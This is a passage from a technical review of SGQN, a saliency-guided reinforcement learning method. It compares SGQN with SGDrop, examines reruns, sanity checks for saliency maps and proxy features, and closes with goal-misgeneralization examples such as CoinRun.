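Three of SGQN's designers, working with a fourth author, later obtained better generalization by training networks to do almost the reverse. In *The Overfocusing Bias of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Bertoin, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) argue that image classifiers tend to rely on too little of each image. They trained a classifier on about 10,000 photographs and tracked its saliency maps. The maps covered whole objects early in training but later shrank to small details, while the gap between training and test accuracy grew.

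Their remedy, saliency-guided dropout (SGDrop), removes the most salient features during training. The network's convolutional layers turn an image into features z, and SGDrop measures the saliency of each feature by multiplying its value by the gradient of the correct class's score, with negative results set to zero. A mask M is then 0 for the top 1% of features and 1 for the rest, and the network learns from the loss

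−log f_c(z ⊙ M),

where f_c is the probability it gives to the correct class. In one network, this removes about 250 of 25,000 features. In the four-pixel example used for SGQN, the consistency loss hides the floor and sky. SGDrop would hide the knee, so the network would have to learn to use something else as well.

The table gives test accuracy, in per cent, for two standard convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet50. The middle column for each network gives the accuracy with SGQN's training method, adapted to classification.

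| Dataset | VGG16, ordinary | VGG16, SGQN | VGG16, SGDrop | ResNet50, ordinary | ResNet50, SGQN | ResNet50, SGDrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 67.2 | 66.0 | 81.0 | 75.0 | 72.9 | 77.5 |
| Imagewoof | 43.7 | 38.1 | 59.6 | 45.8 | 45.6 | 53.6 |
| RSICD | 55.6 | 58.3 | 75.9 | 69.4 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| RESISC45 | 59.3 | 70.8 | 84.6 | 78.3 | 84.4 | 82.8 |
| PatternNet | 90.4 | 94.4 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 98.6 |

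On VGG16, SGDrop clearly had the highest accuracy on all five datasets, and SGQN's method lowered accuracy on two of them. On ResNet50, SGDrop was ahead on the two sets of everyday photographs, Imagenette and Imagewoof, but SGQN's method was slightly ahead on two sets of aerial images. SGDrop did not significantly improve ResNet50 on the much larger ImageNet and Places365 datasets. All figures in the table are averages of three runs.

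SGDrop made the classifier use more of each image, at least judging by its saliency maps. On ImageNet, the strongly salient area grew from 1% of the image to 14%. A box drawn around that area matched the labelled object in 83% of images, compared with 32% after ordinary training.

This is good evidence against the general rule that networks generalize better when they use less of the image. But it doesn't contradict SGQN's results, because the test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs and their backgrounds weren't replaced. A classifier that relies on a dog's ear may fail because the ear is out of view, which is a different problem from an agent failing because it relies on the sky and the sky has changed.

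SGQN and SGDrop may both lead networks to rely on the object itself, though they correct opposite problems. SGQN's agents started with scattered pixels and ended up concentrating on the walker's body. Without SGDrop, the classifiers would have ended up relying on a small detail, and the method pushed them back toward the whole object. If so, whether the selected part covers the object and leaves out its surroundings matters more than how much of the image it includes.

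SGDrop can also sharply reduce accuracy if it removes too many features. In a separate test on Imagenette, VGG16's accuracy fell from 72.6% with 1% of features removed to 18.3% with 5% removed and 6.0% with 7.5% removed. In the main experiment, its accuracy at the 1% setting was 81.0%. ResNet50's accuracy barely changed until the share removed reached 20%. Raising the share gradually during training avoided the collapse.

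### What happened when others ran SGQN

SGQN's lead over SVEA depends partly on who runs the experiments. On video easy, Bertoin and colleagues found that SGQN averaged 906 and SVEA 836 over five tasks, but Grooten and colleagues later found that SGQN averaged 778 and SVEA 845 over six tasks.

One known difference is how many steps the agent repeats each action. Grooten and colleagues used four steps in every simulated task. Bertoin and colleagues used eight for the cart task, two for the finger task and four for the others, but they also published results using four for every task. The table compares SGQN's scores on video easy.

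| Task | Original, separate settings | Original, four steps | Rerun, four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 910 | 910 | 882 |
| Stand | 955 | 955 | 672 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 950 | 950 | 761 |
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 761 | 717 | 798 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 956 | 609 | 592 |
| Average | 906 | 828 | 741 |

The repeat setting explains almost all of the difference on the finger task, and 78 of the 165 points by which the average fell. It can't explain the differences on the standing and ball tasks, because both groups used four steps for those. Grooten and colleagues also averaged scores over the last tenth of training, while Bertoin and colleagues reported scores at the end, but this is unlikely to produce such large differences.

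Failed runs are a better explanation. On the ball task, SGQN's training score in the rerun was 778, with a standard error of 174. Four runs scoring 972 and one scoring 0 would produce both numbers, if the standard error was calculated from the population standard deviation. Bertoin and colleagues reported an average of 971 on this task, so a single failed run may account for the whole shortfall. SVEA and MaDi had similar trouble with the ball. On the standing task, the problem was more specific to SGQN, whose training score had a standard error of 144, compared with 2 for both SVEA and MaDi.

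These failures affect the claim that SGQN learns well more than the claim that it transfers well. On the five tasks that both groups used, SGQN's training average fell from 938 in the original to 753 in the rerun, but it kept about the same share of that average on video hard, 80% in the original and 81% in the rerun. SVEA led on video easy because its training scores were higher and both agents kept nearly all of their training scores there.

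#### How much five runs can show

Many of the finer comparisons are unreliable because they use few runs. SGQN and MaDi had five runs per task and SCPL had three, while Horsch and colleagues used ten. If two methods' scores each have a standard deviation of 60, close to the largest for SGQN on video hard, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between their averages extends 88 points either way with five runs each, and 136 points with three.

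SGQN's leads over SVEA on the walking and finger tasks, 354 and 515 points in the original runs, are far outside this range. MaDi's lead over SGQN on video hard, however, was only 38 points, and one run that fails completely on the ball task can lower a six-task average by about 30 points. The two methods differed by 71 points on that task, with a p-value of 0.74. MaDi was clearly ahead on both cart tasks and SGQN was clearly ahead on walking and finger spinning, differences that are hidden when the two are ranked by their averages.

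### Tasks without a small region to find

All these comparisons use tasks in which a small body moves in front of irrelevant scenery. Yuan and colleagues rebuilt SGQN and the other methods in a common framework and tested them in five kinds of environment, with five runs per task. No method did best everywhere.

SGQN was ineffective at indoor navigation, where the agent sees photorealistic rooms in first person and has to reach a place shown in a picture. It also did badly at driving, where it had trouble learning even during training. In both environments, the agent's body is out of view and the information it needs is spread over the image. Yuan and colleagues set the quantile so that the mask kept 7% of the pixels for navigation and 10% for driving, which may have been too few.

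With walking robots, SVEA did best under mild changes in lighting and colour. SGQN's performance declined under stronger changes, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that it had trouble finding the robot's outline because the robot and its surroundings were similar in colour. If so, selecting pixels by saliency has a weakness that doesn't appear when only the background changes.

SGQN's best result was on changes in camera view, which its designers had not aimed for. In tasks with a robotic hand, Yuan and colleagues moved and turned the camera and changed its field of view. Under the largest changes, nearly every method except SGQN lost its ability to generalize. Overlaying photographs or hiding the background doesn't obviously prepare an agent for a new camera angle, so this is some evidence that the masks do more than remove scenery. Yuan and colleagues credit the saliency maps with making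 the agent more sensitive to the shape and position of objects. However, they didn't test the method without its masks, and they say their version also uses SVEA's augmentation objective.

### Masks of the same size in the wrong place

The most important missing experiment is to train SGQN with masks that hide the same number of pixels, chosen without regard to saliency. SGQN's ablation removes each loss entirely, so it shows that the masks help but not that their location matters. SRCP, the agent trained without rewards, has the same problem. Sun and colleagues found that it outperformed HILP, the method it extends, with either its saliency-guided part or its new policy alone, but neither version used other pixels in place of the salient ones.

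There are reasons to expect random masks to help somewhat. *Mask-based Latent Reconstruction for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) hides random blocks of the agent's input and trains the agent to reconstruct the missing features. This helped agents learn from fewer steps, and hiding about half of the input worked well. SGQN starts with nearly random masks, and Bertoin and colleagues think it can learn from them because neighbouring pixels are similar.

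For a linear critic, we can calculate how random masks would change the consistency loss. Let c_i be the contribution of pixel i to the estimate Q, and let the mask keep each pixel independently with probability p. The expected loss is then

(1 − p)²Q² + p(1 − p) Σ c_i².

The first term depends only on the total, which the critic's ordinary loss largely determines. The second term is smallest when many pixels contribute equally. In the four-pixel example, the contributions are 20, 18, 2 and 4, and with p = 0.5 the second term is 186. If each pixel contributed 11 instead, the term would fall to 121. A saliency mask that keeps two pixels favors uneven contributions, since its loss is 36 for the uneven ones and 484 for the even ones.

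Random masks therefore favour spreading the estimate over many pixels, while saliency masks favour concentrating it on a few. If agents with random masks did just as well on video hard, SGQN's gain could not come from concentrating the estimate on a few pixels. Deep networks aren't linear and can adapt to missing pixels, so only an experiment can settle this.

Research on learning from unlabelled photographs has already used random masks as a control. *Pushing the limits of self-supervised ResNets* (2022) replaced its saliency masks with random ones, and ImageNet accuracy fell by more than 1%. Random rectangles worked better than random points. In *Masking Improves Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning for ConvNets, and Saliency Tells You Where* (2023), masking guided by saliency beat purely random masking only when the hidden patches were spread over both foreground and background. Location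 mattered in both cases, but the first result suggests that its effect can be small, and the second suggests that hiding only one kind of region isn't always best.

For SGQN, a mask of randomly chosen single pixels would be too weak a control, because it would still show a rough outline of the whole scene. A saliency mask from a different frame would have a realistic size and shape but the wrong position. A fixed rectangle in the centre would be a demanding comparison, because the walker stays near the middle of the picture. If the rectangle worked as well as saliency, the agent would gain nothing from finding the relevant pixels itself.

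The shape of a mask can also reveal the answer. In *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery* (2019), a network learned to mask images that contained a handwritten digit and four solid rectangles. It often hid the digit and encoded its identity in which rectangles it left visible. The classifier was about 99% accurate on these images. When the researchers added random openings to the masks, its accuracy fell to about 33% for some digits. Training with such openings from the start kept average accuracy above 93% for every digit.

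SGQN's critic could in principle do something similar, by estimating the value of a pose from the outline of the black region. Its estimates for the full and masked images would then agree even if it still relied on the background in the full image. Revealing random patches of the hidden background would test this, because a critic that ignores those pixels should give almost the same estimate.

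## Do saliency maps show what the agent relies on?

SGQN and SCPL use the critic's saliency map to identify the pixels its estimates depend on. If the map is wrong, the consistency loss protects the wrong pixels, and SGQN's decoder learns to predict a misleading target. Bertoin and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that guided backpropagation, the method behind SGQN's maps, gives good visualizations of reinforcement learning policies. But a map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the network's output.

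### Randomizing the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two checks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the first, they replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, from the top layer, which produces the class scores, down to the layer that receives the pixels. They then compared the saliency maps from before and after. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change a great deal. In the second, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized them, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

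Plain gradient maps passed, but guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies a guided map by a coarser kind of map. For one network, trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones, the guided maps looked virtually the same whether its weights were trained or completely random.

Adebayo and colleagues later corrected their claim that guided backpropagation was completely unaffected by random weights. Randomizing the lower layers does distort the map, but randomizing the higher layers still makes no difference, and the map of a fully random network still closely resembles the input image. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, also found that the guided backpropagation map stayed identical when they randomized only the last layer. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) describes the same result for the higher layers of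 VGG-16.

### Why the guided map resembles the image

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved that in a small convolutional network with random weights and many filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, while the plain gradient is random noise.

A patch of two pixels with brightness (1, 0) illustrates the argument. Suppose there are four filters: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). A filter responds only if its dot product with the patch is positive, so only the first two respond. If the next layer gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1, the plain gradient is (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), which doesn't resemble the patch. The guided rule discards the negative weight and leaves (1, 1). If the weights are −1 and 1 instead, it leaves (1, −1). Over many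 filters, the second numbers cancel and the total is proportional to the patch, (1, 0).

The trained VGG-16 behaved similarly. When Nie and colleagues traced different class scores back to the image, the guided map barely changed, while the plain gradient changed greatly.

Plain gradients can also trace outlines without any learning. Adebayo and colleagues showed that in a network with a single convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. The gradient is the same across uniform areas, so edges stand out. A map that outlines a walker against a plain sky is therefore weak evidence that the critic has learned to use the walker.

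These results weaken two parts of SGQN's rationale. The first is the assumption that its initial masks are close to random. The theorem supports this for the plain gradient, but a guided map should favour bright or high-contrast parts of the frame. SGQN's guided maps should do so only roughly, because its first layer has just 32 filters for windows of 81 numbers (3 × 3 pixels, each with three colour values, in three frames).

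In a trained SGQN agent, the critic has an encoder of 11 convolutional layers, followed by a head of fully connected layers. The head combines the encoder's features with the action and determines how much each feature counts toward the estimated value. If guided maps don't reflect the head, they show what the encoder detects, whether or not the critic uses it, and they barely depend on the action. The SGQN paper doesn't include a randomization check, so we don't know how far this problem extends to its critics. For SCPL, it is unclear which map is used. Sun and colleagues mention the plain gradient in one sentence and guided backpropagation in the next, although only the plain gradient passed the randomization check.

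### Objections to the randomization check

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of images biased the original check. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a correct map should cover the digit. A random network may also respond mainly to the digit, in which case its map will agree with the trained network's map even if the saliency method works perfectly.

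They therefore made images with more than one object. In one experiment, some images contained a rectangle or circle as well as a digit. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape, each to 99% accuracy. For each network, guided backpropagation highlighted the object it was trained to identify. In another experiment, a network had to classify one photograph in a pair, such as an espresso, and ignore the other, such as a baboon. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network, but highlighted both objects for a random network and for one not yet trained on the task.

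A walker in front of a video is more like these images than like a lone digit, so this result favours SGQN. It is also compatible with the earlier failures, because guided backpropagation can show that training has taught the lower layers to ignore the baboon, but not a distinction that only the top layers make. Both of SGQN's losses train the encoder, so the maps may well reflect much of what the agent has learned.

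Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs to the check. One averages over samples to reduce the effect of noise, and the other avoids similarity scores that they consider biased. Even with these repairs, a method could pass and still be uninformative for the purpose at hand, which is why *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the randomization checks necessary but not sufficient.

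SGQN works with any saliency method, so it could avoid this weakness by using plain gradients. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that left the gradients unmodified produced different maps when the model's weights were randomized.

### A small gradient can hide a large effect

Plain gradients have a different weakness, because a network can ignore the tiny changes they measure but react strongly to large ones. Suppose a critic computes

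Q = 40 − 100·max(0, 0.3 − x) + 5z,

where x is the brightness of a knee pixel and z that of a sky pixel. The middle term comes from a unit that lowers the estimate when the knee is too dark. With x = 0.5 and z = 0.8, this unit outputs zero and Q is 44. The unit is saturated, which means that small changes in its input leave its output the same.

| Pixel | Brightness | Gradient | Drop in Q when the pixel turns black |
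|---|---|---|---|
| Knee | 0.5 | 0 | 30 |
| Sky | 0.8 | 5 | 4 |

The gradient ranks the sky above the knee, although the knee matters far more. A mask that keeps only the most salient pixel keeps the sky, so the estimate for the masked image is 14 and the consistency loss is (44 − 14)² = 900. Gradient descent lowers this loss by shrinking the weight of 100 on the knee's unit. It doesn't change the sky's weight, because the sky contributes equally to both estimates. Unless other frames counteract this, the wrong mask trains the critic to rely less on the knee.

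Guided backpropagation doesn't help here. If the knee's brightness fell to 0.2, the unit would become active and the plain gradient would rise to 100. The guided map would still show zero, because the unit lowers the estimate and the guided rule discards negative signals.

DeepLIFT was the only modified form of backpropagation that passed the check by Sixt and colleagues. It compares the image with a reference image instead of making a tiny change. With a black reference, the change in Q per unit of brightness is 30/0.5 = 60 for the knee and 4/0.8 = 5 for the sky, so the knee correctly ranks above the sky.

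### Blacked-out pixels are unfamiliar

Turning pixels black directly measures the effect of a large change, but the result is hard to interpret. If a critic's estimate drops by 10 when the sky turns black, the critic may have been using the sky, or it may never have seen a black sky. Atrey and colleagues point out that a game would never draw such an image, so the network's response to it may not be meaningful. SGQN's masks are an extreme case because they black out nearly the whole frame.

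Training SGQN's critic on masked frames helps it learn but makes the agent hard to compare with others. One common test of a saliency map starts from a blurred image and restores pixels in order of saliency. If the map is good, the network's prediction should recover quickly. SGQN is trained on something very similar, so it would probably beat SVEA on this test even if both relied on the same pixels in ordinary frames. Such tests may also be unreliable in general. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) cites Tomsett and colleagues, who reached that conclusion by running sanity checks on the tests themselves.

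### Changing the game instead of the pixels

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* avoids the unfamiliar images by changing the state of an Atari game and having the game render the new frame. The paper first surveys how researchers used saliency maps, and finds 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

They then tested three hypotheses suggested by the saliency maps of agents that played *Breakout* and *Amidar*. They made each map in three ways: from gradients, by blurring small regions, and by hiding whole objects.

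In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball to destroy a wall of bricks. The maps highlighted a tunnel through the wall, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim for tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Instead, it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. The saliency seemed to depend on the tunnel's location, so it didn't support the claim that the agent aims for tunnels.

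In *Amidar*, where the player covers a maze of paths while avoiding enemies, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, repeatedly reset it to zero, or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected the agent's reward, usually because it died early, but the score's saliency changed over time almost as it did in the normal game. Changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in reward (coefficients between 0.04 and 0.27).

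The map correctly showed that the agent used the score, a proxy feature much like *Sonic*'s timer. But the strength of the saliency barely indicated how much changing the score would reduce the agent's performance.

The third hypothesis was that the agent watched for nearby enemies, and it was based on their looking more salient than distant ones. Measurements over 1,000 frames did not support this. When the researchers moved enemies closer or farther away, the correlation between distance and saliency was never larger than about 0.06 in either direction.

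These experiments cover only two games and one training algorithm. They also set a higher standard than SGQN requires for training, where a mask only has to keep the influential pixels, regardless of how the agent uses them. The results matter more for interpreting trained agents. Bertoin and colleagues take maps that fall on the body as a sign that an agent will generalize better, and claims of this kind failed in these experiments.

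### SGQN's maps from other methods

A measure can stop being informative once an agent trains on it, so Bertoin and colleagues drew maps with Guided GradCAM and occlusion, two methods that SGQN had not used in training. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes. On the cart and finger tasks of video hard, SGQN's maps still highlighted mainly the important objects, while other agents' maps included parts of the background.

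Guided GradCAM adds little evidence, because it is computed partly from the guided map that SGQN trained on, and it failed the same randomization check. Occlusion is better evidence because it measures how the agent's output changes when part of the image is covered. But the comparison consists of example images from two tasks, judged by eye. SGQN had also trained with most of the image missing, which may have made it less sensitive to a covered patch than the other agents.

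### The right region and the return

Sun and colleagues scored how well each agent's saliency map matched the task-relevant region on video hard, averaged over five tasks, rather than judging the maps by eye. Binder (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top Down Randomization Based Sanity Checks*, calls this kind of scoring a localization test and distinguishes it from a faithfulness test, which checks whether changing the highlighted pixels changes the output.

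The F1 score combines precision, the share of highlighted pixels that lie in the region, with recall, the share of the region that the map highlights. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen pixel inside the region is more salient than one outside it.

| Agent | F1 | AUC | Return on video hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA | 0.462 | 0.833 | 467 |
| SGQN | 0.463 | 0.862 | 747 |
| SCPL | 0.566 | 0.908 | 853 |

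SGQN had a far higher return than SVEA but an almost identical F1 score. SCPL had a clearly higher F1 score than SGQN, but its lead in return was much smaller than SGQN's lead over SVEA. If looking in the right place explained the returns, we would expect the largest gain in return to come with a clear gain in F1. SGQN's AUC was higher than SVEA's, but only by 0.029.

A small, precise map can have the same F1 score as a large map that spills into the background. This can't happen if both maps highlight the same number of pixels, k. F1 is then 2T/(k + n), where n is the number of pixels in the region and T is the number of those that are highlighted, so equal scores mean equal T. The SCPL paper doesn't specify whether k was the same for every agent.

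Both measures also ignore how strongly the agent depends on each pixel. In the four-pixel example used to introduce SGQN, a training step reduced the sky's weight but left the order of the pixels unchanged. Further steps could bring that weight close to zero without changing the mask. SGQN may therefore do better than SVEA because it depends less on the background, even if the two agents' maps highlight equally good regions.

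The returns that Sun and colleagues report for SVEA and SGQN match those that Bertoin and colleagues published, so they may come from different trained agents than the maps do. Sun and colleagues also don't explain how they labelled the relevant region or report how much the region scores vary. SGQN may attend to better regions than SVEA, but the scores are weak evidence that this explains its higher return.

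### Tests that would settle the question

A physics simulator can draw the same pose in front of any background, which allows a direct test of what an agent relies on. Let Q(p,b,a) be the critic's estimate for pose p, background b and action a. Two averages measure the agent's dependence on the background and on the pose:

D_background = E|Q(p,b,a) − Q(p,b′,a)|

D_pose = E|Q(p,b,a) − Q(p′,b,a)|.

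Suppose a new pose changes both agents' estimates by 20 on average, while a new background changes the first agent's by 12 and the second's by 3. The second agent depends less on the background, even if the two saliency maps look the same. The same comparison for the actor would show whether the background changes what the agent does. Agents trained with only one background haven't seen the new ones, but the benchmark also uses backgrounds they haven't seen, so the test would measure the kind of failure that matters.

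Researchers could make these measurements and compute F1 scores for many training runs of SVEA, SGQN and SCPL. If dependence on the background predicted return and F1 did not, SGQN's advantage would come from how little it uses the background. If F1 predicted return equally well, SVEA and SGQN might have scored similarly only by chance in the agents that Sun and colleagues measured.

A separate experiment could test the map as a training target by comparing versions of SGQN trained with masks from guided backpropagation, from plain gradients, and from an edge detector, which finds outlines without using the agent's network. Every mask would keep the same number of pixels. If the edge detector worked as well as guided backpropagation, SGQN's success wouldn't depend on the agent's own saliency. If plain gradients worked better, guided backpropagation would have been limiting SGQN's performance.

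The test that needs the least compute would randomize the head of a trained SGQN critic, with no new training, and compare the critic's masks from before and after. Two unrelated masks that each keep 5% of the frame, or about 350 pixels, would share only about 18 pixels. If the two masks shared nearly all 350, the mask would depend on what the encoder detects and hardly at all on how the critic values it.

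## Which feature a self-consistent agent settles on

Even a perfectly accurate saliency map shows only which pixels a critic relies on, not whether it should rely on them. This matters most when a proxy feature predicts the return exactly as well as the intended feature throughout training. SGQN's consistency loss makes the critic depend on less of the image, but nothing in the reward favours keeping the intended feature over the proxy.

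### Two features that agree in training

Suppose a critic sees two numbers, an intended feature x₁ and a proxy x₂, and estimates the return as

Q = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

The true return is x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are always equal in training. If x₁² averages 1, the critic's average squared error is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², so any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly.

Now add a consistency loss with a mask that keeps the feature with the larger weight and hides the other. For positive weights, the total loss is

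(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + λ·min(w₁, w₂)².

The consistency loss reaches zero only when the weights add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0. That leaves two solutions: (1, 0), which uses only the intended feature, and (0, 1), which uses only the proxy. The loss rules out every mixture but doesn't distinguish between these two.

The starting weights determine which feature the agent settles on. Suppose they are (0.4, 0.6) and λ is 1. The critic already fits perfectly, and the mask hides x₁. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers w₁ to 0.32 and leaves w₂ at 0.6. The estimate is now too low, so the second step raises w₂ to 0.616, while w₁ falls further to 0.272. Training continues this way until the weights reach (0, 1). If training starts at (0.6, 0.4) instead, it ends at (1, 0).

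The choice of feature doesn't affect the training score, but it matters when the features have different values. Suppose x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 6 in a new environment, so the correct estimate is 2.

| Weights | Estimate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Intended feature only (1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Even split (0.5, 0.5) | 4 | 4 |
| Proxy only (0, 1) | 6 | 16 |

The even split's squared error is a quarter of the proxy-only critic's, however far apart the features are. The sparse critic is either completely right or completely wrong, so if each outcome is equally likely, its average squared error is 8, twice the even split's. Its average error is lower than the even split's only if training finds the intended feature more than three quarters of the time.

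A low squared error doesn't guarantee a high return, since an agent that heads for a point halfway between two goals may reach neither. But the example shows that relying on one feature is risky when nothing in training identifies the right one. SGDrop hides a classifier's most salient features, which pushes the network toward relying on several.

### What breaks the tie

Data augmentation can determine which feature the agent relies on. If designers add random noise with variance v to x₂ and leave the target unchanged, the average squared error gains a term v·w₂², and (1, 0) becomes the only perfect solution. This result depends on the designers' choice to vary x₂. Noise on x₁ instead would favour the proxy, and equal noise on both would favour an even split. An overlaid photograph covers both the walker's body and its shadow, so it is closer to equal noise.

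The consistency loss can also work against the augmentation. From a start at (0.4, 0.6), the mask pulls w₁ down while the noise pulls w₂, the proxy's weight, down. With λ = 1 and v = 2, the noise pulls harder, so w₂ drops below w₁, the mask switches to x₁, and training ends at (1, 0). With v = 0.25, the mask never switches, and training stops at about (0.17, 0.67). Without the consistency loss, even this weak noise would eventually lead to (1, 0). In this example, v has to exceed λ to overcome a start that favors the proxy. Real critics aren't linear, and SGQN's critic doesn't train on overlaid images directly, so the calculation shows only that such a conflict is possible.

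If the designers don't break the tie between the features, the network's own tendencies determine which one the agent relies on. Suppose the proxy is twice as bright as the intended feature, so x₂ = 2x₁ in training, and both weights start at zero. The gradient for w₂ is twice as large, so ordinary training ends at w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4. The proxy then supplies 80% of the estimate. A saliency mask would keep the proxy, only because it was brighter.

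Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such tendencies in agents that act from images. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, some with one goal and others with two goals in sequence. They gave each agent 276 different pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first. A reward for reaching a red cross gives an agent no reason to prefer a red ring over a blue cross, or the reverse. Yet the agents' preferences were fairly consistent. A single score for each object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the others. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour.

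Their model of these preferences gives each feature a salience. In the simplest version, training raises the goal's total value to a fixed level and divides the increase among the goal's features in proportion to their squared salience. If shape is twice as salient as colour, shape receives 80% of the value and colour 20%, the same split as with the bright proxy. If a second stage of training then keeps the shape but changes the colour, the new goal already has 80% of its full value from its shape. The new colour gets a fifth of the remaining 20%, or 4%, compared with the 20% it would have received without the first stage.

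Brown and Young observed this kind of inhibition in their agents. Preferences from the first stage persisted, and a feature the agent already valued kept it from learning to value a new one. They used one network architecture and trained each agent only once. A version of the model that ignored the order of training predicted the preferences almost as well, so the order probably accounts for a small part of them. None of the agents had masks, but a consistency loss would probably strengthen an early preference, as it does in the two-feature example.

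Agents don't always prefer shape to color. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The feature an agent settles on seems to depend on the objects as well as the network, so designers can't assume it will be the one they have in mind.

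### SGQN's argument about its first maps

Bertoin and colleagues say that SGQN's first masks are close to random but keep enough of the image for the critic to learn from. They add that many other masks would work equally well, so the critic's starting weights shouldn't prevent it from learning the correct values.

They then consider masks that keep too many misleading pixels. They argue that the critic's ordinary loss still pushes it toward the correct values, and that the consistency loss helps choose among critics that would otherwise fit equally well. As the critic and its features improve, the maps become sharper.

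This is a good argument that poor maps won't stop the critic from learning the training task. But when the consistency loss selects among critics, it doesn't determine which feature they rely on. In the two-feature example, it rules out every mixture but allows both (1, 0) and (0, 1). A sharper map would show more clearly which of the two the critic had settled on, but wouldn't make the critic less likely to settle on the proxy.

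Bertoin and colleagues write that many critics can fit the true values while relying on different pixels, and that few of these critics will generalize. They also note that redundant pixels are a cause of overfitting. The same redundancy makes a random mask harmless in training, because a mask can keep either the shadow or the leg if both carry the same information.

SGQN's mask-prediction loss could help break the tie, because it favours features that the encoder can still recognize under an overlaid photograph. But the effect depends on the choice of photographs, and a shadow may remain as recognizable as a leg under the overlay.

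An agent's early focus can also be systematic. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracked ten agents on each of three custom versions of Pong. Their attention went first to the displayed scores, then to the ball or balls, then to the opponent's paddle, and only later to their own paddle. The last shift coincided with better play. These agents had no loss that rewarded them for keeping their early focus. A consistency loss applied while the scores received the most attention would have made the critic rely more on the scores, at least until its prediction errors led it to rely on them less.

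Bertoin and colleagues concede that saliency maps reflect a human idea of how a visual policy should work, and that their losses have no formal link to the generalization gap. The two-feature example shows why such a link would need an assumption about which features stay reliable in new environments. Both sparse critics have zero loss on the same training data, but one has no generalization gap and the other may have a large one, so the training data and losses alone can't guarantee a small gap.

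### AttentionAgent on the wrong road

AttentionAgent, which drives using only the positions of ten selected patches, shows that a bottleneck can have the same problem. Tang and colleagues added a fake lane beside the real track in CarRacing. The agent's attention moved to the fake lane, and the car crossed over and drove there instead. In training there had only ever been one lane, so the edge of any lane was also the edge of the correct lane. The agent could still drive, but it followed the wrong road. (They give no score for this test.)

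The agent failed differently when videos replaced the grass. In one example its attention settled on a cat with a white belly, and the car stopped.

Tang and colleagues also replaced the background with random noise, and the agent trained on the normal track scored −58. The researchers then trained new agents in the noisy environment and varied K, the number of patches each agent could select. These agents attended only to the noise and never to the road, but they still learned to drive to some extent.

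| Patches selected (K) | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 452 | 210 |
| 10 | 577 | 243 |
| 20 | 660 | 259 |

Tang and colleagues call this a noise-avoiding policy. It probably works because noise covers everything except the road, so the controller can use the positions of noisy patches to determine where the road isn't. More patches would outline the road more completely, which would explain why the score rises with K, although scores vary widely between episodes.

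A bottleneck should normally exclude the background, but here the background carried useful information about the road, and the agents learned to use it. They would probably fail on a plain background, since nothing would mark the area to avoid. The narrowest bottleneck also had the lowest score, so restricting the input further didn't push the agent toward the intended feature in this case.

### The coin at the end of the level

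Langosco and colleagues studied agents that keep their skills in a new environment but use them to pursue the wrong goal. They call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. AttentionAgent's drive down the fake lane resembles goal misgeneralization, and its stop in front of the cat resembles capability failure.

The researchers' main example is CoinRun, a platform game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. They trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, always placing the coin at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. Reaching the end had predicted the reward perfectly in training and was apparently easier to learn than going to the coin.

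The number of coins an agent collects can hide this failure, because a character running right will often touch the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. To account for accidental touches, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would touch the coin if it were invisible.

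They also examined the critic, whose saliency SGQN would use for its masks. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic gave high values near the end, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference. Gradient maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. A mask made from these maps would probably keep the wall, and the consistency loss would then train the critic to rely on the wall even more.

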